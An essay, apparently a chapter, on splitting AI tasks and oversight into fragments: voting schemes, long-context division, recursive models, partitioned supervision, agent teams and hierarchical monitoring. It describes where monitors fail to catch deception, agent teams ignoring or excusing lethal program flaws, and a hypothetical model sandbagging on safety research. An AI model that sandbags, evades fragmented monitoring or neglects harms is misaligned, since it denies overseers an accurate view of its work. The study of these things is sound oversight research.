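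Even a low error rate is enough to cause this. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of making a hundred moves without a mistake. The chance falls to about one in 23,000 for a thousand moves and practically zero for a million.

Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the position of every disk and the previous move. The model answered with the next move and the new positions, which went into the next prompt. For every move, the system collected separate answers until one had come up three more times than any other.

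Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With 99 percent accuracy and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, so the chance of a perfect game is roughly one in three. A lead of four raises that chance to 99 percent. The model in the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, was small and cheap but made only about one mistake in a thousand moves, so a lead of three was enough. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

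Voting works well here because the fragments are small. If each answer had covered a thousand moves, with 99 percent accuracy on each move, only about one in 23,000 answers would have been entirely right, and the system would have had to collect tens of thousands of answers to get a few votes for the correct sequence. This is a good argument for small fragments, but it has nothing to do with deception.

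The votes also have to be fairly independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs of the model never got the same move wrong. But in the full game, the first two answers were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took eighteen rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confusion, so their system discarded them instead of trying to repair them.

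Voting doesn't help when most copies of a model give the same wrong answer. Suppose 40 percent of answers are right and the rest are all the same wrong answer. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time. An argument that persuades most copies of an AI overseer would therefore be more likely to win a vote than to persuade a single copy.

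The puzzle also suits this method unusually well, with three advantages that a reviewer of page 164 of the waterworks report lacks. First, the researchers knew how to split the puzzle before they started and put the winning strategy in every prompt, much as Prony's mathematicians planned the sums for his clerks. Second, the positions of the disks show everything a player needs to know about the earlier moves, so nothing is lost from one fragment to the next. Third, each move has one right answer, which a short computer program could find.

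Meyerson and colleagues said they tested whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could think of one. They called it a central question whether there are important problems that can't be split into tiny tasks. They also suggested that agents with such tasks and a restricted view would be easier to audit and less able to collude. That may be true, but their experiment didn't test it, because none of the agents had a reason to deceive anyone.

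### Long texts, whole and in pieces

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied tasks that are harder to split. They distinguished three ways that dividing a long text among workers can go wrong. The answer may depend on links between pieces, while each worker reads only one piece. A worker may make mistakes within its own piece, and tends to do so more often as the piece gets longer. The aggregator may also combine good partial answers badly. In their model, each problem leaves some fraction of the ideal score and the fractions multiply, so if each leaves 90 percent, the system keeps about 73 percent.

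One of their tasks was to find, for example, the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one worker has 1, 5 and 9, and another has 2, 6 and 10. If each reports the second-smallest number in its piece, the aggregator receives 5 and 6 but not the right answer, 2. In their system, another model, the planner, rewrites the instructions so that each worker reports its two smallest numbers. The aggregator then receives 1, 5, 2 and 6, and can find the right answer. Scores on this kind of task were visibly lower with plainer instructions that didn't coordinate the workers.

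The texts were about 128,000 tokens long, or roughly 95,000 English words. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one model, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Task | Whole text | Pieces of 64,000 tokens | 16,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value that goes with a key | 15 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Find a number by its rank in a list | 9 | 39 | 57 | 50 | 47 |
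| Work out which character a script has masked | 18 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Dividing the text helped a lot with the first two tasks. On the second, Llama with 16,000-token pieces easily beat GPT-4o, a stronger model, which scored 33 percent when it read the whole list. But on the masked-character task, smaller pieces gave worse results. Identifying a character from a script requires noticing who talks to whom and what they know about each other, and those clues may be in scenes far apart. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference on this task.

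These models date from 2024. Later models handle long texts better, but their accuracy still falls as the texts get longer. In *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark that requires models to combine information from throughout a text, GPT-5 scored 86 percent at 8,000 tokens and 46 percent at 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91 to 62 percent.

A model may judge five pages better on their own than in the middle of two hundred, because the other pages interfere with its judgment. The calculating offices hardly had to consider this reason for dividing the work. If so, the waterworks town would benefit from giving AI reviewers short fragments, as long as each fault they were looking for fit inside one.

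### Comparing every pair

Some tasks that depend on pairs of items are easier than the counting bound suggests. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a system that stores a long text in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model directly. The top-level model starts with little more than the text's length and opening words. It then writes programs that read parts of the text, send passages to other models with questions about them, and combine the answers.

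One of their tests has twenty questions about a list of entries, and each question involves nearly every pair of entries. The F1 score is 100 only if the model lists everything it should and nothing else. Although the texts were only 32,000 tokens long, GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it read them directly. It scored 43.9 when it could write programs but not call other models, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 when the called models could also call others, up to three levels deep.

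This is possible because nobody has to read both entries of a pair together. Each entry in the test is a question, and only its category matters. A program can have a model classify the entries one by one and then compare the categories itself. A thousand entries make 499,500 pairs but need only a thousand short labels, which keep the information the final answer requires.

The system still has to find a suitable way to divide the task, and Zhang and colleagues found that its first attempt greatly affected the result. They also gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems with connected steps. It solved 38.7 percent on its own, 50.6 percent with the recursive system, and 65.6 percent when the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems. In mathematics, its score fell from 26.0 percent to 5.6 percent with the recursive system alone, but rose to 32.0 percent with the hints. In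 chess, the recursive system raised its score from 36.6 percent to 93.0 percent without hints. The recursive method was the same in both subjects, but the model was evidently much better at working out how to divide chess problems.

More levels of calls don't always help. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 23.1 on the test with pairs when it used one level and 21.1 when it used three, because it often made errors in its programs and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

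Other systems can do as well with less delegation. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives results for GPT-5 on 199 questions from Oolong, about texts of up to 4 million tokens. The model scored 59 percent when given the whole text, 64 percent with the recursive method, and 72 percent as an ordinary coding agent, which can write programs to explore a text. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from being able to choose what to read. The top model in a recursive system has this choice because it can send a question about any page and then a follow-up, but a reviewer who receives five fixed pages does not.

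### Experts who can only say no

These systems were all doing a task, but judging someone else's work raises a different problem when no judge knows enough to recognize the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* offers a partial solution. Suppose an AI has to say which of four diseases a patient has, and each disease belongs to a different medical specialty. A hospital picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the disease is in that specialist's field. If the answer is no, the hospital can rule out one disease, but it still doesn't know which of the other three the patient has.

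These refusals are enough to estimate how often the AI is right. Suppose it is wrong in 30 percent of cases. When it is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the disease the specialist ruled out is the one the AI named, so this will happen in 10 percent of cases. The hospital can observe the 10 percent, multiply by three, and conclude that the AI is wrong 30 percent of the time. In general, if there are K options and the AI avoids the excluded one in a share q of the cases, its estimated accuracy is

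A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

which gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 in this example.

A refusal contains less information than a full answer, so the hospital needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many refusals to get an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is nearly four times as many with four options and 70 percent accuracy, but 71 times with sixteen options and 20 percent accuracy.

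The researchers tested the formula on existing benchmarks. On a set of medical exam questions, refusals alone gave an estimate of 91 percent, and the model scored 93 percent on the full set. On a small set of Japanese company reports from sixteen industries, the estimate was 11 percent, compared with 19 percent from a sample of correct answers, and the possible error was larger than either number. No specialists took part. The researchers produced the refusals from the answer keys, so the experiments tested the statistics but not whether a cardiologist would know when to say no.

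Each specialist has narrow knowledge but can read the patient's entire file. The protocol's designers point out that it can therefore work for tasks that nobody can break into parts. But it needs a list of possible answers, and its result is an average, so the town could learn that an AI's safety assessments are right 70 percent of the time and still not know whether to believe the one about its waterworks.

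### Splitting up the wrong question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (May 2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering several kinds of task, including detecting deception. They recruited more than 420 people online. In one experiment, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered them. When its confidence on a subtask was below 80 percent, it passed that subtask to a person. It then combined the answers.

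The researchers tried this only on questions where the model was least sure of its original answer. Splitting up the questions raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long passages, 18 for a very difficult academic exam, and 10 for factual questions whose answers people could look up. All three kinds of question divide into parts that people can answer separately. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. The participants were members of the public with no special training in science, which may partly explain the drop.

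The gain was zero on all three tests of deception. The model had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. If that AI was giving advice about gardening, the subtasks were all about gardening, so the participants could have answered every one correctly without learning anything about the deception.

The tests used very few questions. From each source except one large one, the researchers selected only the least confident tenth, which comes to between ten and thirty questions. Changing about six answers could account for the whole drop on GPQA. But the explanation for the failure on deception is convincing even without the numbers, because anyone can read the subtasks and see what is missing. The waterworks town would make the same mistake if it asked forty reviewers whether the chemistry, the statistics and the software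 were correct, and asked no one whether the report was trying to hide something.

On the deception tests, the model's confidence was also no better than a coin toss at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could not be used to tell when the model needed help. In one of those tests, people who read whole cases without assistance got 83 percent right by majority vote, slightly more than the model's 82 percent. The people were good at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at noticing technical threats.

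Another result in the study gives a little support to the idea that working on fragments protects judges from being swayed by the model. When people saw the model's top two answers with explanations, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, on those it had got wrong. They had mostly learned to agree with the model, a pattern that people who worked on subtasks didn't show. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the subtask group saw the model's proposed answers. If they didn't, hiding the answers could explain the difference just as well as splitting the questions.

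### When safety is nobody's task

Like the model that wrote about gardening, a team of AI agents can leave out an important question when its members divide the work, even though each has been trained to care about safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

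In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 of them to reach the 95 percent target, which would have raised the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

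Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The difference was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from its model's capability or from the team's behaviour on another task.

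Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out what had happened. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. They were also less likely to discover that the program was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Agents often ignored the problem, made excuses for it or left it to somebody else. The researchers call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

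Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence for their explanation, with some reservations. The model that read the transcripts already knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its findings, though it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one of the five models.

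The programmer agents had narrow assignments, but they shared a workspace, and any of them could have checked the whole program by running it at any time. They neglected to do this. In factored oversight, they would be unable to, because the system would hide the rest of the work from them.

The researchers then tried several ways to help the teams. In some, much like the waterworks review, a reviewer had to approve each programmer's part. The reviewer might be a separate agent, another programmer or the manager. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped with some models but not others.

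Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the finished program's safety and could change any file, whoever had written it. In the sepsis task, a safety lead raised the teams' scores by 26 points on average. Having the manager write a safety document for everyone raised them by 15, and doing both raised them by 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though with one model it closed only part of the gap. In a third set of tests, teams wrote business proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with things like avoiding sanctions. An independent ethics lead improved those proposals.

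The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It made individual programmers more cautious about their own parts, but it didn't make teams test more or find more problems. So a better instruction sheet can improve the work on each fragment, but somebody still has to look at the whole.

All the models came from one company, and the study treats a single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and safety. These teams had no deceiver either, but they still missed dangerous results that the same model, working alone, would often have found and fixed.

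### Harm that appears only in aggregate

Companies that run AI systems have started to review many actions together because harmful work can be spread over fragments that each look harmless. In 2025 Anthropic described a method for monitoring models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. One request to click a button on a website might be part of an ordinary test of the site, but thousands of similar requests might be *click fraud*, the use of fake clicks to cheat advertisers. A monitor that checks each request separately cannot tell the two apart.

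*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed summarizing individual interactions and then summarizing the summaries, so that a reader at the top can see the overall pattern of use. OpenAI had summarized whole books in a similar way in 2021. The method works only if the lower summaries keep the right details. If they mention only that the user "tested a website", the reader at the top won't know that it was the same advertisement every time. The paper presented the method as early research that needed improvement. The method divides the reading to give one reader a wide view, as the Signal Corps clerks did for the indications officer.

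OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about single agents that work for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to such a model after it failed in ways the tests before its release had not revealed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of the model's whole trajectory, the sequence of actions it takes in a task. A model that keeps trying for hours has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and earlier steps may make a later one suspicious.

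Some problems might not show up clearly even in a complete trajectory. Suppose a model quietly did worse work whenever it thought a task was safety research. It might finish 20 percent of hard programming tasks whose descriptions mention safety, and 30 percent of equally hard tasks whose descriptions don't.

The model would leave at least 70 percent of the tasks unfinished under either description, so an unfinished task would not be suspicious by itself. If the tasks were independent, a tester would need roughly 300 under each description for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a gap of this size from luck. A person who read one attempt from beginning to end might notice a strange excuse, but could not measure the gap. To measure it, someone would have to suspect that the description mattered and then set up the same work under both descriptions.
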